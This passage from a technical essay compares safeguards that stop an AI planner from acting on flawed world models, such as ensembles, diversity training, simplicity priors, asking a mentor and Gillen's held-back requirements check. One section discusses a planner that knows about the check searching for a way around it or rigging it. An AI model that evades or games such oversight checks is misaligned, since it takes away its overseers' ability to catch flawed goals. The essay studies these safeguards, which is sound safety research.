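Diversity therefore helps only if it rises by more than the members' average loss. When every member is already right and confident, any disagreement makes the ensemble worse. Suppose four networks each give the correct answer a probability of 99%, so the ensemble's logarithmic loss is 0.01. If training pushes one network down to 60%, diversity rises by 0.02, but the members' average loss rises by 0.13, and the ensemble's loss goes up to 0.11.

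Large networks are right and confident on most images, so forcing them to disagree mostly affects images where disagreement can only do harm. Small networks make more mistakes, and forcing them to disagree can reduce the mistakes they share. Discouraging disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles about as good as before or better.

Abe and colleagues then built more than 1,000 ensembles from networks with different designs. Mixing designs helped slightly when the networks were equally good. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which gave very similar answers. This suggests spending computation on better models rather than more varied ones. Kim and colleagues found, however, that more accurate language models share more of their errors, which is a drawback if the ensemble is meant as a safeguard.

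These results are weaker evidence against D-BAT, which asks for disagreement only on new inputs. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have reported gains from using additional data. They also found that forced diversity can help large ensembles predict numbers, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. A world model that predicts stopping distances makes this kind of prediction. Finally, they judged ensembles by their combined prediction, whereas a safeguard may need one member to disagree even if the average gets worse.

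For the robot, stronger networks without forced diversity would reduce ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging its distance from a door on a matt floor. A rival trained to make different predictions from the robot's model on shiny floors would not reduce those mistakes. But if every strong network ignores shine, they will all predict that the robot can safely brake late on a shiny floor.

### Signals from a single network

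A single network's predictions sometimes become cautious on their own. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant value as inputs become less familiar. This value is close to the best prediction a network could make without the input. For a classifier, that is the mix of classes in the training data. The pattern appeared on eight datasets of images and text.

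They argue that training tunes each layer's weights to the few combinations of features that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those combinations poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. That leaves the network's constant terms, called biases, which add up to roughly the best constant prediction.

Developers can design the training so that predicting that constant leads the system to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a fixed answer is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. If the network falls back on these averages, the system will abstain, because 0 is higher than −3.5. In the experiments, the system abstained more often as the images became less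 familiar, and it earned much more reward than an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained.

A network trained on the robot's records to predict stopping distance would instead fall back on a dangerous constant, 0.3 m, because every recorded stop took that distance. Model A gives the same answer. Predicting rewards wouldn't help, because late braking succeeded all 200 times and its average reward would be 1. With Kang and colleagues' rewards, that average drops below zero only if more than a fifth of the recorded attempts end in a crash. An image classifier can learn about failures without having to record any, since each labelled image shows that nine answers are wrong.

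The drift isn't universal either. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and they don't know exactly when the drift will occur. Rocha and colleagues note that networks with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalisation diverge instead, as in the example of the robot at 2 m/s. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one layer which rescales its signals to a standard size keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within limits for any input. Their experiments on ordinary networks support this result. But a prediction within limits can still be unsafe, as 0.3 m is on the shiny floor.

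Other single-network methods output a measure of uncertainty directly. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares one such method with an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. They were almost equally accurate, at 92.5% and 92.6%. The single network scored 91.6 at detecting photographs of house numbers, against 84.8 for the ensemble, and the two did equally well on new kinds of object.

A cautious default would be most useful when something spoils the input. If grease covers the robot's camera, the signal inside its network may shrink and the network may default to "stop". A rival search confined to the last layer could easily miss the problem, because changing the weights on very weak signals hardly affects the prediction. The shiny floor is harder to handle, because a network whose training never required it to detect shine may process a clear image of the floor as it would any ordinary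 one.

### Asking for help on unfamiliar ground

An agent can also ask a mentor for help whenever its situation is new, whatever its models predict. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in a self-driving car. The mentor steers the agent away from irreparable mistakes, so the agent never has to learn by making them.

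Asking about every new kind of floor could protect the robot from dangers that no model in its hypothesis class can express. Suppose the floor by the door is a thin cover over a stairwell. A and B describe only stopping distances, so no setting of their parameters predicts a fall. The robot would still stop and ask because this kind of floor is new to it.

A detector of unfamiliar situations would miss dangers that look familiar. If someone has put clear wax on a matt floor, or the brakes have worn down since yesterday, the robot will see nothing new. Tu Trinh and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024 in the platform game CoinRun, where sophisticated detectors failed to notice when the coin had moved from its usual place. A simple rule worked better, which was to ask for help after spending a while on a level without solving it. That rule suits a game that allows many attempts, but the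 robot can break the door on its first attempt.

The opposite error is to ask when the data already settle the answer. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a function that repeats like a wave, then tested them on points far from the training data. For 56.3% of those points, anyone who had worked out the formula could calculate the answer from values already covered in training. These points were on average farther from the training data than the points whose answers were still open, so a detector based on distance gave stronger warnings for them.

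The robot would make the same error on a matt floor of an unfamiliar colour. A and B both predict 0.3 m there, so the robot would continue if it compared them without contrived rivals like C. A detector that reacts to colour would make it call for help.

When no mentor is available, the agent can take a safe fallback action or give up. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the instruction raised safety by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Quitting is a good option for an agent that hasn't started an irreversible action, but a moving robot has to decide while it can still brake.

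### Holding back some of the requirements

None of these signals detects a plan that works as predicted but does something the AI's designers never wanted. Jeremy Gillen's 2025 post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes a check for this, modelled on testing a network with held-out data. Designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways, give the planner some of the requirements, and hold back the rest. If the plan also meets the held-back requirements, the goal was more likely to have been well specified.

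In one of Gillen's examples, the planner's goal is hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The requirements held back from the planner include normal use of energy and water, no loud noises and no change in the number of people in the house. A plan that violates one of them suggests the stated goal has a loophole. Designers can't keep revising the goal until some plan passes, because they would then be fitting the goal to the test.

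A planner that knows about the check could look for a way around it. Gillen therefore suggests building the check into the agent's goal. Let *g* be the stated goal and *q* the held-back requirements.

1. The agent works out what plan it would make if it cared only about *g* and expected to carry out the plan without a check.
2. Its world model predicts whether that plan would also satisfy *q*.
3. If it would, the agent pursues *g*. Otherwise it shuts down.

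Gillen intends the agent to want an honest result, as a patient wants an accurate medical test. One commenter objected that patients want accurate results because accuracy serves their own goals, which may not be true of an AI with the wrong goal. Gillen also assigns a higher value to shutting down, so that if the agent did rig the test, it would rig it towards shutdown. The scheme depends on keeping knowledge of the check out of step 1. Gillen considers this feasible, but the post reports no experiments.

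Steven Byrnes objected that the check, in blocking loopholes, may also block good solutions that nobody expected. People call a surprising plan clever or a loophole depending on whether they like the result, and Byrnes sees no structural difference between the two.

Gillen replied that a loophole, unlike a clever plan, exploits a gap between the stated goal and what people really want. If the held-back list contains only things people really want, a clever plan will pass. Byrnes then distinguished real requirements from guesses about what a solution will look like. Holding back requirements that seem redundant is good engineering, but holding back guesses rules out unexpected solutions. Gillen agreed and conceded that the post may have included too many guesses. Its coffee list, for instance, requires the agent to use the kitchen kettle, which would rule out a perfectly good coffee machine.

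Byrnes's distinction seems to answer most of the original objection, but designers still have to list what they want. A list of real requirements can also be incomplete, and a harmful plan might satisfy everything on it.

Suppose the robot's stated goal is to reach the next room within ten seconds, and the fastest plan is to drive through the glass door. Models A, B and C all correctly predict that the door will break, so comparing them reveals no disagreement. A held-back requirement to make no loud noise would stop the plan. The reverse happens with the shiny floor. If the check uses model A, which predicts a quiet stop half a metre from the door, late braking passes every requirement.

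### A fair comparison at equal cost

Comparing one network with an ensemble, or an ensemble with a long search, gives one side more computation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that training the members at the same time saves hours but doesn't reduce total computation or storage. Which method uses less computation also depends on the number of decisions. If training a network takes as much computation as 10,000 searches, adding an ensemble member uses less than searching before every action only after about 10,000 actions, ignoring the computation needed to run the extra member.

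*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found that four networks gave about 85% of the gain from eight on tables of data. One natural test is therefore to compare eight plain networks with four networks plus a search for rivals, using the same total compute for each option. Abe and colleagues' results suggest adding one larger network as a third option. The test should also penalize asking people questions, or a robot that always asks will win.

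The main measure should be how often a safeguard approves an action that causes harm. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a related quantity, average wrong agreement, which is the share of comparisons between pairs of models in which both give the same wrong answer. Five models form ten pairs, so three test cases give 30 comparisons. If both models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, the score is 0.4. For the robot, the equivalent is how often every model predicts a safe stop and the robot crashes.

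Developers would have to compare the methods at the same rate of needless stops, because a method can reduce crashes just by stopping the robot more often. They would also need to report performance on familiar floors. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), more elaborate ensembles of ten or twenty members detected unfamiliar data better than plain ones but did worse on familiar data.

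The choice of test cases could decide the result. QUAM beat or matched ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, but no planner had picked those images to exploit a model's errors. A fair test would let a planner search against each safeguard for the same amount of time. It would include new floors that are safe, new floors that are slippery, familiar-looking floors that have changed, and badly specified goals, each scored separately. Developers would have to choose every method's settings without seeing these cases. They would also have to repeat the test with different sets of recorded stops, because with only 200 stops the ranking could depend on which ones the robot recorded.

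## How heavily to penalise contrived rivals

The result of such a test would also depend on how heavily each method penalises complicated rivals. Model C, in which the brakes have worked until today and now fail, fits the 200 stops as well as A does. A robot that takes C seriously will never approach a door. But a robot that dismisses every rival more complicated than A will also dismiss B, and may drive into the glass.

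### A rival against every action

Anyone can build a model like C against any plan. Take the agent's own model *M*, its present situation *s** and the action *a** it intends, and define

*M*′(*s*, *a*) = disaster if *s* = *s** and *a* = *a**, and *M*(*s*, *a*) otherwise

*M*′ fits the data exactly as well as *M* because the agent has never been in precisely this situation before; at the very least, the time is different. The same method can produce rivals that predict harm from stopping, such as a model in which the floor gives way under any robot that stops here. An agent that accepts an option only if no rival predicts harm from it therefore can't accept any option, even doing nothing.

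Philosophers call this the new riddle of induction. Nelson Goodman posed it using the invented word "grue", which in a common version means green until some future date *t* and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but imply different colours for emeralds after *t*.

Whether grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with grue and "bleen" (blue until *t* and green afterwards) would have to define green as "grue until *t* and bleen afterwards", so green would seem contrived to them.

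According to Kelly's *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), Goodman's own answer was to prefer concepts that have tended to work out in the past. This favours grip, which has a long record of success, over "works until today", which has none. The answer is harder to apply to a neural network because it forms its own features during training, and these may not match the concepts that have served people well.

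### Requiring fit or penalising complexity

The methods in this table restrict rivals in different ways, and some of them do nothing about C.

| Restriction | Example | Penalty for complexity | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hypothesis class | Rejectron | None within the class | Allowed if the class can use shine | Excluded if the class can't use dates |
| Slack on fit | QUAM | None, unless the prior adds one | Allowed | Allowed |
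| Changes to the last layer only | QUAM on large image networks | None | Allowed if the network already detects shine | Excluded unless some feature singles out today |
| Prior that halves with each bit | Universal induction | Yes | Loses some weight | Loses more weight |
| Posterior cut-off | The α rule | Only through the prior | Depends on its weight | Depends on its weight |

A limit on fit can't exclude C, because C fits perfectly. A small hypothesis class or a search of the last layer can exclude C, but only because the program can't express it. The same restriction also excludes B if the program can't express shine. The posterior cut-off requires a rival to be credible, but if A, B and C start with equal weight, a low cut-off keeps all three.

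The best-known way to penalise complexity is to treat each hypothesis as a computer program. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the weight of a program *p* as 2^−ℓ(*p*), where ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the resulting prior follows both Epicurus, by keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Occam, by giving simpler explanations more weight. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so any real system must approximate it.

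### Weighing A, B and C

Suppose B takes 10 bits more to describe than A, and C takes 25 bits more. Relative to A, their weights are

- **Model B:** 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001
- **Model C:** 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003

The 200 stops leave these ratios unchanged. For simplicity, suppose that braking late on the shiny floor never causes a crash under A and always causes one under B or C. Averaging across the models then gives a crash risk of about 0.1%, nearly all of it from B. If the limit is 1%, the risk is low enough for the robot to go ahead.

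The α rule of Bengio and colleagues keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. With α at 0.0005, B stays because its posterior of 0.001 is above the cut-off, and C drops out. The highest remaining risk estimate is 100%, so the robot stops. On a matt floor, A and B both predict a safe stop, so it brakes as planned.

These are the verdicts a designer would want, and any α between the weights of C and B gives them. That range is wide, because B's weight is more than 30,000 times C's. However, the example's α is too high for the rule's guarantee, which at 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000 if B is true. An α of 1 in 25,000 would meet this requirement and still exclude C, whose weight is 1 in 34 million.

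The rule also limits how many rivals can stay on the list. Each theory that stays must raise the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If the top theory has 99.9% of the posterior and α is 0.0005, the list can hold at most three theories. If the top theory has only 1%, the list can hold about 9,200. So when one simple theory dominates, most contrived rivals can't affect the decision, however many someone invents.

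The example makes the rule look better than it is by treating B as a single model. The recorded stops don't determine how much shine lengthens the stopping distance, so B is a family of models. If the program lists ten versions of B separately, all predicting a crash, and divides B's weight equally among them, each has a weight of about 0.0001, which is below the cut-off. The rule then drops all ten and the robot hits the glass, although the total weight on slippery floors hasn't changed. Averaging would still give a 0.1% chance of a crash.

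Averaging with a lower limit, such as 0.05%, would stop the robot in both versions of the example. But it would also stop the robot wherever A itself predicted an ordinary risk of 0.1%, for instance from people stepping into its path. The α rule can tolerate ordinary risks of up to 1% and still react to an unlikely theory that predicts disaster. To keep that advantage, designers would need to group similar theories before applying the cut-off.

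### The verdict depends on the language

The figures of 10 and 25 bits depend on the language of the descriptions. They suit a language with a short word for shine and no easy way to mention dates. A robot's software might describe dates more easily than shine, because it could receive the date as a single number from its clock but have to compute shine from thousands of camera pixels. Suppose that in the robot's language B takes 25 extra bits to describe and C takes 10.

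| With α at 0.0005 and a 1% limit | Shine cheap, dates costly | Shine costly, dates cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Rival on the list | B | C |
| Matt floor | Go | Stop |
| Shiny floor | Stop | Stop |
| Shiny floor, after testing the brakes on a matt floor today | Stop | Go |

In the second language, the robot stops at every door, because C predicts that its brakes will fail today on any floor. It can disprove C by testing its brakes on the matt floor behind it. That leaves only A on the list, and the robot then drives across the shiny floor and brakes too late. Changing the language reverses the verdict, even though the data and the rule stay the same.

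The choice of language affects the size of the penalty as well as the order. In Python, B's formula is 18 characters longer than A's. At eight bits per character, that is 144 bits, which would give B a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, too small to survive any practical cut-off. A code with short symbols for common ideas would penalise B far less.

A mathematical result limits how much the choice of language can matter. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) explains Solomonoff's idea of a universal machine *U*. For every other machine *V*, there is a string *v* that makes *U* behave like *V*:

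*U*(*vx*) ≃ *V*(*x*) for every program *x*

Any program for *V* therefore also runs on *U* with *v* added to the front. Switching universal machines can change the length of a description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. Kelly replies that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so someone could find a machine that reverses any given set of rankings.

The constant does limited harm to prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the sequence follows a computable rule, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Data can quickly outweigh a bad choice of machine. If the robot's stopping points vary by about a centimetre and B is right, one stop on a shiny floor would give about 10,000 bits of evidence against A.

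An agent that chooses its own actions may never collect that data. If its language has a short description of "braking on any new floor is fatal", it won't brake on one, so it won't find out that the claim is false. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a universal prior. They show that an unlucky or adversarial choice of the machine that defines this prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and that no general result limits the damage.

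One could require a "natural" machine, such as one that a standard reference machine can simulate with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems that deserve more work, because the contrived hypothesis becomes the simpler one if grue and bleen are basic terms.

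Kelly adds that simplicity depends on the sensors as well as the programming language. If an instrument reports green as 0 and blue as 1, a long run of green is a simple string of zeros. If it reports grue as 0 and bleen as 1, the same string means a long run of grue. For the robot, a camera driver that outputs a number for shine would lower the penalty on B, so an engineer who chooses the driver also chooses which dangers the robot will consider.

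### When the penalty is too strong

Training a neural network implicitly penalises complexity, and the penalty can be severe enough to hide useful explanations. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made datasets in which several cues each predicted the right answer. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. One cue needed a single straight line, and the others needed four pieces.

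The networks used only the simplest cue. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. This held even with one simple cue and 249 complex ones. When the team removed the simple cue, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. In another test, the networks still relied on the simple cue even though it was right only 95% of the time and each complex cue was always right, and they made errors on about 5% of new examples.

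Ordinary ensembles didn't solve the problem, because no member used the complex cues. The robot's case is even harder because shine never varied in its data, whereas Shah and colleagues trained their networks on data with complex cues that predicted the answers.

These datasets were designed to produce simplicity bias. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

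In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to redesign the activation function, the small formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. The aim was to improve predictions on new examples, and they tested more than 20 existing datasets. For classifying images, the program found functions close to those engineers already use, so the usual bias suits that task. For tables of data and predicting numbers, it found functions that improved accuracy by making the networks learn more complicated rules. Stopping distance is a number, which suggests that a standard network may be too strongly biased towards simplicity for the robot's task.

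More data can overcome the penalty if the data are of the right kind. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its data. The total is the length of the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. A more complicated model becomes worthwhile after

*N* = (extra bits to describe the model) / (bits saved per example)

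If B took 10 extra bits and saved half a bit on each stop, it would become the better description after 20 stops. On matt floors it saves nothing, so *N* is infinite and switching to B would never give the network a shorter description.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark all helped to predict the answer, to different degrees. They varied how reliable and how complicated these cues were. The predicted amount of data at which a network would switch cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual amount. However, real networks switched gradually, and the theory assumes that each candidate model uses only one kind of cue.

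The experiment also showed why a penalty is useful. With enough data, the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which predicted better in training but could fail elsewhere. A simplicity penalty delayed that switch, so removing the penalty could make a world model less reliable in new places, even before anyone searches for rivals.

### When the penalty is too weak

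In the exploding bandit, the α rule with α near 0 rejected almost every action, although none of its theories was contrived. With models like C in the set, a weak penalty would make the robot reject almost every action, every day. Its owners would probably switch the safeguard off, and would then have no protection from B.

More data of the usual kind wouldn't help. If C predicts that the brakes will fail today and they work, a new version can predict that they will fail tomorrow. A language model asked to object to a plan can write such exceptions as fast as the robot refutes them.

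At any one door, ignoring B is a much worse error than heeding C, because it breaks the glass rather than wasting a few minutes. This favours a weak penalty where stopping does little harm. But a robot that stops at every door does no work, and stopping isn't always safe, as when a surgical robot is halfway through an operation. So the right penalty depends partly on the task and on what the system can do instead of acting.

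### Does simplicity lead to the truth?

The philosopher Kelly doubts that a preference for simple theories can show which theory is true. An instrument can indicate something only if it responds to it, and Occam's razor favours the simple theory however complicated the truth is. Kelly compares using the razor to reading the temperature from a broken thermometer with no mercury in it.

Bayesians have a well-known defence of favouring simple theories. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complicated theory in *k* ways. Each theory starts with half the weight, and the complicated theory's half is split equally among its versions. If the data then rule out all but one of those versions, the simple theory is *k* times as probable as the one that remains. Kelly replies that this advantage comes from dividing the weight equally between the two theories, and that it would disappear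 if the weight were divided equally among all *k* + 1 possibilities. The ten versions of B pose the same problem, because the result depends on what counts as one theory.

Another defence is that a learner biased towards simplicity will eventually reach the truth. Kelly points out that almost any other bias would too, given enough data, and compares the defence to claiming that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

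In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend simplicity against a related objection from Daniel Herrmann, who argued that algorithms favouring the most complex hypotheses could be equally efficient. They argue that such "Anti-Occam" algorithms are impossible once one includes everything that makes an Occam algorithm work. But they present Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as evidence that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

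Kelly argues that preferring the simplest theory minimises changes of mind. Suppose a machine emits a finite number of particles at unpredictable times, and a scientist must work out the total. A scientist who always answers with the number seen so far changes the answer at most once per particle. One who has seen two and guesses three may have to go back to two if no more appear, then return to three if another does, which adds reversals that the first scientist never makes.

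This argument avoids the problem with grue, because renaming the observations doesn't change how often a scientist can be forced to retract. But it gives the robot little help. Under this argument, the robot should start with A and switch to B when a shiny floor proves slippery. One change of mind does a scientist little harm, but the robot would learn of its mistake by breaking the door. The argument also seems to apply equally to B and C, since both add a complication that the data haven't yet revealed. It supports A as a working theory, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rivals when a mistake would do serious harm.

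### When the rivals are goals

The problem is worse when an AI has to infer what a person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person by a reward function *R*, for what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π = *p*(*R*) and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

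Suppose a person always brakes early near glass doors. Several explanations fit:

- The person wants the doors intact and plans fairly well.
- The person wants nothing and simply follows a rule to brake early.
- The person wants only to brake early and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to break the doors and plans so badly that the opposite happens.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows how the person would behave in every situation, so further observation can't help. They ask whether a preference for short descriptions would pick out the right explanation. The second and third explanations can be built from the behaviour with a few simple operations, so in any reasonable language they are almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. The fourth reverses both the planner and the reward, which takes only a few extra bits.

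They also argue that the right explanation is longer than these, because it has to record which behaviours are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for wine or chocolate. They don't prove this claim, but they support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed that second step. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might be an account of what they want and how they plan. In that case, the "simple" alternatives would have to contain the right explanation and add something to it, which would make them longer. Showing that the right explanation is complicated isn't enough to show that a simpler one exists, because human behaviour is complicated too. Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. A physicist could explain the history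 of the universe by a law that lists every event, yet most people still think simplicity helps physicists find real laws.

Armstrong agreed that the second step has much weaker formal support than the first, but replied that physicists mainly want to predict events. This corresponds to predicting a person's behaviour, which doesn't require splitting it into wants and mistakes. Armstrong argued that an explanation that also identifies which actions are mistakes contains extra information, just as a compressed file of two pictures is usually larger than a file of one. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since the shortest description of the behaviour might already contain the information about mistakes. Kokotajlo still suspected, for other reasons, that simplicity alone is not enough.

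Kokotajlo seems right that the paper doesn't establish its second step, but the reversed goal is still a serious problem. If reversing both parts adds 5 bits, the reversed goal has 1/32 of the right goal's weight, and an α of 0.0005 would keep both. Whatever the robot did to a door would then be harmful under one of the two goals. Raising α above 1/32 would remove the reversed goal, but the same setting applied to world models would also remove B. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs some assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which it can't get from observing behaviour alone.

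### What would settle the matter

World models are easier to deal with, because their designers can check a penalty against experience. They can, for instance, replace the penalty in bits with a frequency wherever records exist. Suppose brakes failed once in every million stops across a large fleet of similar robots. Then a model in which they fail at this stop should get a weight of about one in a million, whatever language is used to describe it. If 8 of the last 400 new kinds of floor were slippery enough to cause a crash, the risk on the next one is about 2%, and the robot would stop even if it averaged across models and accepted risks of up to 1%.

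Someone still has to choose a language, which here means deciding what counts as a new kind of floor. But people can use accident records to argue about that choice, which they can't do when choosing between universal machines.

Where no such records exist, researchers could study past failures in which a system met conditions outside its data and someone later found the cause. For each case they would write the true explanation and a large number of contrived ones, using only what was known beforehand, and measure the complexity of each in bits. Marty and colleagues' method can measure this for a neural network by training it on data in which only one cue is informative and adding up its excess errors on unseen examples until it has learned the cue. A cue that takes longer to learn gets a higher bit count.

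If the true explanations nearly always take fewer bits to describe than the contrived ones, and this holds in several reasonable languages, a cut-off between them would be justified. If the lengths overlap, any cut-off will either exclude some real dangers or make the robot stop for imaginary ones. Designers would then do better to work on quick experiments like the trial stop, which can show whether B is right however many bits it takes to describe.

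## Whether the rivals include the truth

A trial stop can show the robot whether B is right only if B is among the models it has. Suppose it has five models, and all of them predict a safe stop. If any of them is right about the shiny floor, they all are, and the robot can go ahead. Otherwise all five are wrong, and the robot gets no warning.

Developers train models to disagree partly in the hope that one of them will be right. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested two methods of doing this. D-BAT trains a second model to contradict the first on unlabelled inputs, while DivDis trains models to give independent answers on those inputs. They scored each method by the best model it found, which assumes that someone can always identify that model, so real users should expect worse results.

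### Each method needs the right unlabelled data

Success depends heavily on the spurious ratio, Benoit and colleagues' term for the share of inputs on which a misleading rule gives the right answer. If a classifier tells cows from camels by the background, the ratio is 1 in training photographs where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, 0.5 in unlabelled photographs that show each animal equally often on each background, and 0 in unlabelled photographs that show only cows on sand and camels on grass.

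Benoit and colleagues work through a simple case with points in a square. The correct rule sorts points by left or right half, but the training points come only from the top left and bottom right quarters. Sorting by top or bottom half fits these points just as well, and the first model has learned that rule instead.

- **Ratio 0:** the unlabelled points come from the other two quarters, where the first model is always wrong. D-BAT's second model contradicts it everywhere, which makes it the correct rule. DivDis's second model has to agree with the first on half the points, so its boundary runs diagonally and half its answers are wrong.
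- **Ratio 0.5:** the unlabelled points cover the whole square. The correct rule now agrees with the first model on half of them, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT still rewards total contradiction, and its second model reverses every answer, even on the training points.

They prove this for straight boundaries, using a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another. The same pattern appeared in digit-and-vehicle images, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from each method's best. Adjusting the weight on disagreement didn't make up the loss.

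The effect was much smaller on celebrity photographs in which hair colour coincided with gender. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 lowered D-BAT's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised DivDis's from 84.8% to 86.1%. At a ratio of 1, where the unlabelled photographs no longer separate the two cues, both accuracies fell to about 74%.

For the robot, the misleading rule is that speed alone decides whether it stops in time. D-BAT would work best on footage that shows only slippery floors. But the developers can't work out the ratio without knowing which floors are slippery, and if they knew that, they would have little need for the second model. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and using the estimate to decide how to combine the two methods.

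### The network matters as well

Benoit and colleagues also ran both methods with ten combinations of network design and earlier training. D-BAT's second model classified 79.2% of the Office-Home test images correctly with the best combination and 61.9% with the next best. On the altered Waterbirds data, DivDis's accuracy on the worst group was 70.5% with the best combination and 49.4% with the next best. The combination that worked best for DivDis on Office-Home reached only 22.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, so success on one task was a poor guide to success on the other.

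Extra models didn't close these gaps. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. Increasing DivDis from two heads to five left its best score almost unchanged, and using 64 made it worse.

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues reversed which of two networks succeeded by changing only the unlabelled data. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained the networks to tell the groups apart. They also used two misleading rules, one that a simple network tends to learn and one that the image network ResNet-18 tends to learn. All the training images fitted the true grouping and both misleading rules. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy, where 50% is chance.

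| Unlabelled images | Simple network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the simple network's rule, and ResNet-18's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict ResNet-18's rule, and the simple network's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network succeeded only when the unlabelled images always contradicted the rule it had learned first. Developers could arrange this only if they knew in advance which mistake their network would make.

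The wrong second models weren't arbitrary, either. In a related test, Benoit and colleagues trained fresh pairs of networks on the answers of D-BAT's models and measured how often each pair agreed on new images. The pairs agreed 82% of the time, almost as often as pairs trained on the true labels (83%) and far more often than pairs trained on partly random labels (63%), even though D-BAT's accuracy was only 60%. A network can therefore readily learn a false rule, and a penalty on contrived rivals may not remove it.

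### Many different rivals can all be wrong

A hypothesis class that can give any combination of yes-or-no answers on *N* new inputs allows 2ᴺ combinations. Nobody can train that many models, so developers hope that a few very different ones will cover the possibilities. But Benoit and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of *N*, there are 2*N* − 1 models that all fit the training data, any two of which disagree on at least half the new inputs, and none of which does better than chance on those inputs.

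Four new floors are enough to show how. Suppose late braking ends in a crash on all of them, and write C for a predicted crash and S for a safe stop. Seven models predict

SSSS, CCSS, CSCS, CSSC, SSCC, SCSC, SCCS

The first is model A. Any two of the seven models disagree on at least two floors, and none is right about more than two floors. The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2*N* sequences of length *N* in which any two differ in at least half their places. Relabelling the answers makes one sequence the truth, and removing that sequence leaves the 2*N* − 1 wrong models.

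The proof shows that such a set exists, but not that training would produce it. Diversity alone doesn't guarantee a good model, so the learning method also has to favour rules that hold in the new conditions.

The 2026 thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes attempts to produce useful diversity without unlabelled data. Its first method trains a network, finds the directions in its weights that matter most, and prevents the next network from using them. On the digit-and-vehicle images, early networks used only the digit, while later ones relied heavily on the vehicle.

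The method brought almost no benefit on larger networks, probably because a network can relearn the same features in rearranged form. The thesis reports a test of how well a simple classifier could use features from ensembles trained on ImageNet to classify a different set of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with the method and 29.8% with networks that differed only at random. A second method, which penalises a network for grouping images the same way as earlier networks, reached 35.7%.

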